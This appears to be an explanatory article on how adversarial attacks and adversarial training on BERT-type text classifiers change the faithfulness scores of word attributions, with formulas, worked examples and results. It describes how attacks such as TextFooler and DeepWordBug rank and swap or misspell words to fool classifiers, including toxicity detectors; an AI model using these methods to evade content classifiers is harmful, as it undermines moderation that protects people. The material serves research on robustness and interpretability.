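# How adversarial attacks and adversarial training change the faithfulness of explanations for text classifiers

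## Attributions, faithfulness scores and adversarial training

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label film reviews as positive or negative, online comments as toxic or acceptable, or news items as world, sport, business or science. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, most often BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters that Google released in 2018, or its close relative RoBERTa. Such a network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and computes a probability for every class. It predicts the class with the highest probability, and people usually read that probability as the model's confidence.

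A text classifier's output doesn't include reasons for its prediction. A common way to explain the prediction is an attribution, which scores each word or token by its contribution. For the text "a warm and funny film" and the class "positive", one would expect high scores for "funny" and "warm" and a score near zero for "a". Researchers grade the attribution by removing or masking the top-scored words and measuring how much the prediction changes.

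Attacks on the classifier complicate this grading. An adversarial example is a text altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, though its true class stays the same. Adversarial training shows the model such examples with the correct answers so that it learns to resist them. Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the grade all concern how a prediction responds when a few words change. Most experiments that directly study them together date from 2021 to 2024 and use models of BERT's size, far smaller than the systems most people now use.

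### How LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP score words

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting probabilities. Write $z'$ for the list of ones and zeros that records which words a copy $z$ still contains, $f(z)$ for the classifier's probability on that copy, and $w$ for a list with one weight per word. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

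$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that stay close to the original text $x$. These weights are the word scores, and LIME keeps only a handful of words so that a person can take them in. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, and found the classifier leaning on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training texts, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. They also concede a limit: if the classifier is strongly non-linear even in the neighbourhood of the text, there may be no set of linear weights that describes it well.

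Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, works from inside the network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes a little. Raw gradients make poor scores wherever the output has levelled off. Take $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but at 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Integrated gradients get around this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, meant to stand for an absence of signal, to the real input $x$:

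$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline is an embedding of all zeros, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. The token scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in output between the text and the baseline. Using 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximates the integral to within 5 percent. The 2017 paper also argued that the method is the only one of its family that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work produced counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of axioms that only this method satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

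SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. Imagine adding the words of a text one at a time and crediting each word with the change in output at the moment it arrives. The credit depends on the order, since "funny" does something different to a text that already contains "not". SHAP averages the credit over all possible orders. With $W$ for the set of words and $f(S)$ for the expected output when only the words in $S$ are known, the score of word $i$ is

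$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq W \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|W|-|S|-1)!}{|W|!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, so programs have to estimate the sum for anything longer than a short phrase. One method, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression but replaces its hand-picked closeness weights with ones Lundberg and Lee derived to make the fit return Shapley values.

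Integrated gradients and SHAP are both based on reasonable axioms, but they can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed this example, call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". So different scores for the same prediction don't prove that either method is wrong about the model.

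### Faithfulness and plausibility

The faithfulness of an attribution is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. This is separate from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, or how well it matches the words that people marked as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had no part in the prediction.

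Checking whether users make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words over the highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgment and human labels kept out of faithfulness tests altogether. Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

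Measurements also show that a method can do better than another on one of the two qualities and worse on the other. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence, and compared several kinds of word score on them. One was attention, the weights by which a network mixes information from different tokens. On film reviews, attention matched the human marks better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of agreement), while LIME did better on comprehensiveness, a faithfulness score explained below (0.187 against 0.129). This pattern did not hold on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, where LIME did better on both.

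### AOPC, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and fidelity

Researchers cannot directly observe what a neural network relied on, so they test it indirectly. If the model relied on the highest-scored words, removing them should damage the prediction. A faithfulness score is the numerical result of some version of this test. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the test assumes some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of one another, though they do not necessarily endorse this assumption.

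The best-known version began with images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, overwrote small squares of a picture with random pixels, starting with the squares that an explanation ranked highest, and tracked how fast the classifier's score for the class fell. They named the average fall the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a text $x$ of $N$ words and an order $r$ in which to remove them, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it as

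$$\text{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i})\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class originally predicted and $x \setminus r_{1:i}$ is the text without the first $i$ words in the order. Samek and colleagues divide by the number of steps plus one, because they count the untouched input as a step, so values from different papers are not always on quite the same scale.

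Comprehensiveness is AOPC with the highest-scored words removed first, and higher is better. Sufficiency is AOPC with the lowest-scored words removed first, and lower is better, because removing words that the attribution ranks as unimportant should have little effect on the model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues originally defined sufficiency as the drop in confidence when only the top-scored words are kept. Keeping the top $k$ words is the same as removing the rest, so the two definitions agree at any single step, but they average over different steps. The ERASER version averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens, while the formula above runs through the whole text one word at a time.

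Fidelity counts words instead of measuring confidence. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, mask tokens in order of attribution, most important first, by putting the model's token for unknown words in their place, and stop as soon as the predicted class changes. If that takes $C_k$ of the $N_k$ tokens in text $k$, then over $K$ texts

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{N_k}$$

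(Some authors use "fidelity" for how well a simple stand-in model reproduces the original model's predictions, which is a different quantity.)

This example uses invented numbers to show how the scores behave. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, both classify "a warm and funny film" as positive with probability 0.95, and that for both, an attribution ranks the words in the order funny, warm, film, and, a.

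| Words masked so far | A: P(positive) | A: drop | B: P(positive) | B: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | – |
| funny | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| funny, warm | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| funny, warm, film | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| funny, warm, film, and | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| all five | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

For classifier A, the drops add up to 2.45, so comprehensiveness is 2.45 / 5 = 0.49. The prediction changes from positive to negative when the second word is masked. By then, 2 / 5 = 0.4 of the tokens are masked, so fidelity is 0.6. For sufficiency, the words are masked in the opposite order. Suppose that masking "a", then "and", then "film", then "warm", then "funny" gives A the probabilities 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.45. The drops are 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50, and average about 0.15.

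The same words affect classifier B in the same order of importance, but less strongly. Its comprehensiveness is 1.60 / 5 = 0.32, which is lower but still respectable. Its fidelity is zero because the probability of "positive" never falls below one half, so the procedure masks every token without changing the predicted class. A text whose prediction never changes gets the worst possible fidelity, however good the ranking was.

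This happens with real models. Crothers and colleagues show an excerpt from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a BERT-type classifier called positive with a probability of about 99 percent. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the three words that integrated gradients ranked highest, lowered this to 72 percent. Masking more words raised it again, to 86 percent and then to 95 percent when only "words" was left. Neither masking nor deleting the words changed the class, so the text counted as a complete failure even though the attribution had found the words that mattered most.

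A perfect attribution does not guarantee a particular AOPC value. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models, in which each input's true contribution is its weight. One model has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the other 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and both output 1.0 when all four inputs are present. Removing inputs in the correct order gives the first model a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and the second 0.90. The second model scores better because it puts most of its weight on one input, although both explanations are exactly right. Their proposed correction, normalised AOPC, rescales each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removing words could produce for that model and text. A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the explanation and the model, which adversarial training changes.

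### Attacks as a search

An attacker who wants to fool a text classifier has to find a text that changes the prediction and still means the same thing. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put this as two conditions on the altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$:

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

where $F$ returns the predicted class, Sim measures similarity between texts and $\epsilon$ is the least similarity the attacker will accept. Trying everything is out of the question. A twenty-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has $11^{20}$ variants, about 700 billion billion. Most attacks therefore take a short cut: rank the words by importance, substitute the important ones first, and check each time that the meaning has survived.

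TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, ranks words by deleting them one at a time and then swaps the most important ones for synonyms until the class changes. The importance of a word $w$ in a text with true class $Y$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w)$$

the loss of confidence when the word disappears, plus a bonus if the deletion alone is enough to change the class. The program skips stop words such as "the". For each remaining word, from the top of the ranking down, it collects up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word embeddings built for finding synonyms. It discards those with a different part of speech, and then those that move the whole text too far from the original according to a separate sentence-comparison model. If any surviving candidate changes the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar. Otherwise it takes the candidate that lowers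 the confidence most and goes on to the next word. On short film reviews this cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 percent while changing 16.7 percent of the words. On the longer reviews of the IMDB film site, changing 6.1 percent of the words took accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 percent.

Three other attacks recur in the experiments on explanations. DeepWordBug, from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues' *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), scores each token by its effect on the prediction, for instance by replacing it with "unknown". It then misspells the highest-scoring tokens, turning "Artist" into "Artsit". HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses the model's gradients to estimate which small swap would hurt the prediction most. It explores combinations of swaps with beam search, which keeps the few most promising candidates at each step.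 The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts, replaces words with their neighbours in an embedding space, and combines the most damaging texts into new variants.

TextFooler, DeepWordBug and the genetic attack are black-box attacks, which need only the model's outputs, while HotFlip is a white-box attack, which needs access to the model itself.

### Training against attacks

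Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make its loss $L$, a measure of error, small on the training texts. Adversarial training adds a second term for attacked texts. In the form that Yoo and Qi (2021) use in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, with $A$ for the attack and $y$ for the correct class, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \bigl(L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\bigr)$$

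The first term keeps the model accurate on clean texts. The second penalises it for getting the attacked versions wrong, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them; Yoo and Qi weigh the two equally. The attack depends on $\theta$, since a text that fools the model now may not fool it after more training, so ideally one would make new adversarial examples at every update. For text, this takes too much computation because a single example can require tens of thousands of runs of the model. Yoo and Qi therefore generate a fresh batch before each pass through the data and attack only part of the training set.

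The other main approach never writes an altered text. It leaves the words alone and shifts their embeddings by a small amount $\delta$, in whatever direction raises the loss most:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Bigl(L(\theta, E(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, E(x) + \delta, y)\Bigr)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for the text and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the shift $\delta$. Gradient methods from computer vision find a damaging $\delta$ quickly, without a synonym list or grammar check, but a shifted embedding usually doesn't correspond to an actual word. Training on shifted embeddings trains the model to keep its predictions stable under small shifts in general, rather than to tolerate particular readable substitutions, as training on rewritten texts does. The two kinds of training may therefore affect explanations differently.

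Here, an ordinary model is a classifier trained without adversarial training, and a robust model is the same classifier trained with it. A robust model can still be vulnerable to some attacks. Yoo and Qi trained BERT on examples from A2T, an attack of their own that takes less computation, and then tested it against TextFooler. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0 to 66.0 percent on IMDB but rose slightly on Yelp reviews, from 55.9 to 57.9 percent.

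### The same ranking serves the attacker and the explainer

TextFooler's importance score is an attribution. It measures how much confidence a word's removal costs, which is also the first step of the comprehensiveness test. DeepWordBug's replacement with "unknown" is the very operation by which Crothers and colleagues mask a token when they compute fidelity. Attacks that rank words by gradient overlap with gradient-based explanations in the same way, and Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, spell out the algebra. Close to an input $x_0$, the probability of class $c$ is approximately

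$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + w_c \cdot (x - x_0)$$

where $w_c$ is the gradient. Someone explaining the prediction reads the large entries of $w_c$ as the important features. Someone attacking it moves the input in the direction $-w_c$, because that lowers the probability fastest.

Masking can also work as an attack. Crothers and colleagues give an example from a news dataset, in which BERT classified a report about a recall vote on Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez as world news. When an attack changed "vote" to "election", the model classified the report as business. Masking only "vote" had the same effect. A human reader would still call both versions world news, so the masked text meets the definition of an adversarial example, though a clumsy one. The case of "a warm and funny film" is less clear, because masking "warm" and "funny" removes the praise, so a changed prediction is not an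 error.

The two standards therefore conflict for some texts. Faithfulness scores are high when removing a few important words sharply changes the prediction, while adversarial training trains a model to keep its prediction when those same words are altered. A lower score after such training could mean worse explanations, or only a steadier model, as with classifier B. This raises three questions. Do attacks change the faithfulness scores, so that explanations of attacked texts score differently from explanations of clean ones? Does adversarial training change the scores? And does either change the explanations themselves, that is, which words rank highest?

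## Theoretical reasons why robustness could raise or lower a faithfulness score

### Smoother models suit linear explanations

An attribution gives each word a single number, which works best if the model behaves like a weighted sum near the text. If the output curves sharply between similar inputs, neither a gradient nor LIME's linear fit reliably predicts the effect of changing a word. Liu and colleagues suggest an unstable function surface as one possible reason why raw gradients make noisy explanations. Another is that the model may be too complex for any linear approximation.

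Adversarial training on small shifts of the input reduces the bending. One way to measure this is to compare the loss after a shift $\delta$ with the loss that the gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ predicts:

$$g(\delta; x) = \bigl|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)\,\bigr|$$

The measure is zero when the gradient predicts the new loss exactly. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) applies it to adversarially trained image classifiers and finds that the loss is more linear when the training attack takes more gradient steps to find the worst shift. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) finds that the loss surface curves strongly in some directions before adversarial training and is nearly linear afterward. Simple attacks then worked about as well as complex ones, because a few gradient steps were enough to find a damaging shift.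 An explanation that uses the same gradient should also benefit from the more linear loss.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, connect smoothness to faithfulness more formally. Their infidelity measure asks how well an attribution $\Phi$ predicts the effect of a random change $I$ to the input:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I \cdot \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

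Lower infidelity is better. A second measure, sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution within a given distance of the input, so low sensitivity means high explanation stability. If the attribution varies much faster around an input than the model's output does, infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. But stability alone is little evidence of faithfulness, because an attribution that returns the same scores for every text is perfectly stable and useless.

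Two ways to make an attribution more stable are to average the attributions of many nearby inputs and to retrain the model adversarially. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, averaging cut the sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Adversarial retraining also lowered both measures in the image experiments of Yeh and colleagues. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) favors retraining because averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, whereas retraining can improve both stability and faithfulness by changing the model that the attribution has to describe.

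This argument applies only partly to word removal. Infidelity depends on the size of the model's responses. If retraining halves every change in the output and the attribution halves with it, infidelity drops to a quarter of its value, although the explanation is no better. The linearity also holds only for small shifts, and removing a word is usually a large one. A smoother model may change its output less when words are removed, which lowers AOPC even if the explanation now ranks the words better. Smoothing is therefore a reason to expect gradients and LIME to rank words better, but only a weak reason to expect higher scores.

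### Small shifts to every feature remove weak features

A stronger case for a rise comes from linear classifiers, where one can work out the worst attack exactly. Let $x_i$ be the features of a text, $w_i$ their weights, $b$ a constant called the bias, and $y$ the true class, written as $+1$ or $-1$. The margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who may shift every feature by up to $\epsilon$ does most damage by moving each one against the sign of its weight, which costs $\epsilon|w_i|$ per feature. The worst-case margin is therefore

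$$y(w \cdot x + b) - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose each feature is centred midway between its averages in the two classes, and let $a_i$ be the average of $y x_i$, which measures how strongly feature $i$ goes with the class. A weight $w_i$ then adds $w_i a_i$ to the average margin, but the attack subtracts $\epsilon|w_i|$, so the weight gives a net gain only if $|a_i|$ exceeds $\epsilon$. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) illustrates this with classifiers that tell two handwritten digits apart. The ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the class, while the robust one used a small number of strongly correlated pixels. Some weak correlations arise by chance, just as heads and tails typically differ by around $\sqrt{N}$ in $N$ tosses of a fair coin, and ordinary training gives weight to these too.

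Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, carry the argument from weights to attributions. They analyse one average training step for a one-layer model, meaning a weighted sum followed by a fixed function such as the one that turns scores into probabilities. Take a group $S$ of features that is independent of the other features once the class is known. If at least one of its weights is not zero, the group's average change in weight satisfies

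$$\overline{\Delta}_S \leq \overline{g'}\,(a_S - \epsilon)$$

Here $a_S$ is the group's average strength, counted as negative if the weights point the wrong way, and $\overline{g'}$ is a non-negative factor that is larger while the model still makes large errors. If $\epsilon$ exceeds the strength, the weights shrink towards zero. For these models integrated gradients also have an exact formula, with $u$ as the baseline:

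$$\text{IG}_i = \bigl(F(x) - F(u)\bigr)\,\frac{(x_i - u_i)\,w_i}{\sum_j (x_j - u_j)\,w_j}$$

A feature with zero weight gets a zero score, so sparse weights give sparse attributions.

In their second theorem, which concerns stability, Chalasani and colleagues show that the adversarial loss exactly equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty. The penalty is the largest sum of absolute integrated gradients of the loss between the input and any neighbour within $\epsilon$. Integrated gradients between two inputs add up to the difference in loss, and under the worst shift every feature's share has the same sign, so the penalty equals the extra loss that the attack causes. Chalasani and colleagues use the penalty as a proxy for the change in a model's attributions from one input to another, which they justify by intuition, not proof.

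They also measured the sparsity of the attributions with the Gini index, which is 0 when all features have equal scores and approaches 1 when a single feature has the entire score. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percent, while a penalty on the sum of absolute weights raised the index by only 0.004. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarial training raised it by 0.081 and the weight penalty by 0.022. The weight penalty did almost as well as adversarial training for one-layer models but much worse for deep ones, so sparse weights probably don't explain the deep networks' sparse attributions. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks either. The study trained no language models, and the closest of its five datasets to text was Spambase, a table of 57 numerical features of emails, on which a one-layer model's Gini index rose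 by 0.17.

If the same thing happened in BERT, faithfulness scores would probably rise, because removing the top few words would take away most of what the model used, as in the linear model of Edin and colleagues that put most of its weight on one input. This could explain the higher AOPC that Yoo and Qi measured after adversarial training in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. But a sparse attribution is faithful only if the model relies on few words.

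### Removing words favours spreading reliance

Text attacks usually change a few words a lot rather than shifting every feature a little. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) compares an adversary that moves each feature within a small box with one that deletes a limited number of features. The deletion adversary suits Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two inputs differ.

For a linear classifier, an attacker who may remove $k$ words takes the ones that contribute most to the correct class. With $c_i = y w_i x_i$ for the contribution of word $i$, the worst-case margin becomes

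$$y(w \cdot x + b) - \bigl(\text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest positive } c_i\bigr)$$

Now the cost depends on how unequal the contributions are. A classifier loses least when no small group of words carries the decision.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers against this attacker. In an artificial task, one of twenty features had a weight of 5 and the rest had weights of -2. As they deleted the strong feature from more test examples, the error of a standard support vector machine rose, while the error of the classifier trained against deletion stayed roughly constant. They then used Spambase, the email data on which Chalasani and colleagues later found sparser attributions. With only 50 training emails, the deletion-trained classifier made fewer errors than the standard one, even with no words deleted. On a second collection of 5,000 emails,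 its advantage lasted up to about 20 deleted terms, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class. Deletion training should spread a classifier's reliance over more features because of its objective, but Globerson and Roweis measured only errors, not attributions.

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, state that sparsity makes a classifier more susceptible to this attacker. They prefer dense classifiers, which spread weight over many features, and get them by capping the size of the largest weight. Their objective also sets a target margin proportional to the total value of the features that remain after the attack. A classifier that met this target would lose confidence gradually as words were removed, whereas comprehensiveness is highest when confidence collapses at the first removal.

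### Two classifiers with exact explanations

A small example shows how much the two pressures can make faithfulness scores differ. Take a five-word text whose true class is positive, and let each feature be 1 if its word is present and 0 otherwise. Two linear classifiers both have a bias of -1. Model A gives one word a weight of 3.0 and the others 0, while model B gives every word a weight of 0.6. With all five words present, both models produce a logit of 2.0, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.88. Each model's attribution lists the words' true contributions, so it is exact.

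| Words removed, most important first | A: score | A: P(positive) | B: score | B: P(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | -1.0 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | -1.0 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 3 | -1.0 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | -1.0 | 0.27 | -0.4 | 0.40 |
| 5 | -1.0 | 0.27 | -1.0 | 0.27 |

Model A changes its prediction after one removal, so its fidelity is 1 - 1/5 = 0.8. Model B changes its prediction after four, so its fidelity is 1 - 4/5 = 0.2. Comprehensiveness is 0.61 for A and 0.34 for B, and sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.12 for A and 0.34 for B. Model A scores better on all three metrics, yet its explanation is no more accurate than B's, and an attacker can change A's prediction by deleting only one word.

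Model B's scores also don't measure the quality of its attribution. All its words count equally, so a random order would get the same scores of 0.2 and 0.34. For model A, a random order would average a fidelity of 0.4, so the gap between 0.4 and 0.8 does reflect the quality of the ranking. Part of the difference between A and B therefore comes from the range of scores each model allows, a problem that normalised AOPC addresses.

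Explanations and attacks constrain each other in these two models. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attributions, mentions an analysis that relates the two through hitting sets, which are sets that share at least one member with every set in some collection. In model B, any two words are enough to keep the prediction positive, so a deletion attack has to remove at least one word from each of the ten pairs, which takes four removals. In model A, a single word is enough, so the attacker only has to remove that word.

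### Masking as a form of attack

In a linear model with an exact attribution, masking words in order of importance is the strongest possible deletion attack, so no attacker can change the class by masking fewer words. Training that forces the attacker to mask more words must therefore lower fidelity.

Whether the lower score is desirable depends on whether masking changes the text's true class. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work that treats adversarial examples as a subset of counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed input that gets a different prediction, and it is adversarial when the new prediction is wrong. The masked text at which the predicted class changes is roughly a counterfactual explanation, so it is adversarial only if its true class has stayed the same.

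About 91 percent of the Wikipedia comments in Crothers and colleagues' validation set were not toxic. Masking words in an inoffensive comment will hardly ever make it toxic, so the true class usually stays the same. On 86 percent of the sampled comments, a RoBERTa classifier kept its prediction however many tokens were masked. Its fidelity was only 0.118, which Crothers and colleagues suggest may be a sign of resilience. Removing the insult from a toxic comment, however, should change the prediction. A well-trained robust model should therefore lose fidelity mainly on texts that keep their true class after masking.

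### Predictions for each type of attack

We can also use models A and B to compare the attacks a developer might train against. The margin before the attack is $m$.

| Attack used in training | Worst-case margin | Model A | Model B | Expected effect on faithfulness scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature shifts by up to $\epsilon$ | $m - \epsilon\sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ | $2.0 - 3.0\epsilon$ | $2.0 - 3.0\epsilon$ | Rise, if weak features drop out |
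| All shifts together have length up to $\epsilon$ | $m - \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ | $2.0 - 3.0\epsilon$ | $2.0 - 1.34\epsilon$ | Fall, if reliance spreads |
| Removal of $k$ words | $m$ minus the $k$ largest contributions | $-1.0$ for $k \geq 1$ | $2.0 - 0.6k$ | Fall |
| Synonym swaps | Depends on the synonyms' weights | Not fixed | Not fixed | No change or fall |

In the first row, both models have absolute weights that sum to 3.0, so this attack hurts them equally. The attack favours a sparse model, with a few large weights, only when some features are better evidence than others, because dropping the weak ones then helps.

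In the second row, the limit applies to the straight-line length of the whole shift, and the advantage moves to model B. So we can't predict the effect of "training on shifted embeddings" without knowing how the training measures the shift. Results from image classifiers partly support this distinction. *Robust Explainability* reports that networks trained against shifts of limited length gave attributions that were better at emphasising important features, while those trained with a limit on each feature were better at identifying unimportant ones, as we would expect from the pruning of weak features.

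Synonym swaps are the case where the effect on fidelity is hardest to predict, and most adversarial training on rewritten text uses them. Suppose model A's one important word is "funny" and the attacker replaces it with "hilarious". If "hilarious" has no weight, the swap does the same damage as removing "funny". Training can fix this by giving "hilarious" a weight of 3.0 as well, in which case the model resists the swap but still depends on one word, and its fidelity stays at 0.8. Training can also fix it by spreading the model's reliance over other words, which lowers fidelity. We can't tell from theory alone which of these will happen in a given network. Similarly, a model trained on misspellings may learn to recognise "Artsit", or it may learn to classify the text without using that word.

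### What the linear case leaves out

In a linear model, the effect of removing a word is the same whatever else the text contains. Real classifiers have to handle phrases such as "not funny", and robustness may make them depend more on combinations of words. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) constructs a classification problem where a linear classifier can be accurate on clean data, but a robust classifier has to combine features non-linearly.

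Redundancy alone can mislead an attribution. Suppose a model predicts "positive" if a review contains "funny" or "warm", and this review contains both. Removing either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so the model is robust to single deletions. But an attribution that deletes words one at a time gives both words a score of zero and may rank them below an irrelevant word. Shapley values split the credit equally between them. In this case robustness makes the deletion-based explanation worse, and its low faithfulness score is correct.

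The linear example also assumes that a missing word contributes nothing, but BERT has no such neutral state. Crothers and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of whole texts before and after masking. For short film reviews, which averaged about 12 tokens, masking two important tokens could move the representation far from those of the training texts. Adversarial training with synonym swaps or small embedding shifts doesn't train the model on texts with most of their words masked. Its predictions on such texts can therefore move in either direction, even if the training has made them stable for texts close to the original.

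## Experiments that attack the text and examine the explanation

Most attacks on text classifiers try to change the prediction. When one succeeds, researchers can compare the explanation of the wrong prediction with that of the original, correct one. A smaller group of attacks tries to change the explanation while keeping the predicted class the same.

### Fidelity on attacked texts

In 2023, Crothers and colleagues measured fidelity on clean and attacked texts. They used eight ready-made classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa for each of four datasets: SST-2 (short film reviews), Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments (both labeled toxic or acceptable), and tweets about climate change. The classifiers came from a benchmark that also included texts that had fooled them, generated by DeepWordBug, TextFooler, the genetic attack and HotFlip. The researchers ranked the tokens with integrated gradients.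 The table shows fidelity in percent, before any adversarial training.

| Model and dataset | Clean texts | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Genetic attack | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 49.1 | 69.0 | 87.9 | 79.8 | 77.1 |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 30.4 | 70.3 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| BERT, Civil Comments | 10.3 | 18.8 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 47.3 |
| BERT, climate tweets | 67.8 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
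| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 45.5 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 11.8 | 42.3 | 53.3 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 5.0 | 13.5 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| RoBERTa, climate tweets | 72.2 | 55.2 | 73.1 | 51.9 | 47.9 |

Fidelity was higher on the attacked texts in 29 of the 32 comparisons. For BERT on film reviews, it rose from 49.1 to 87.9 under TextFooler, meaning that masking about an eighth of the tokens was enough to change the prediction, compared with about half on clean reviews. All three exceptions come from RoBERTa on the climate tweets, where only TextFooler's examples scored higher than the clean tweets, and by less than one point.

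### How masking undoes an attack

Crothers and colleagues attribute the rise to attacks changing as few words as possible, which makes the wrong prediction depend heavily on those words. Integrated gradients give them high scores, so the fidelity procedure masks them early and the model soon returns to its original class.

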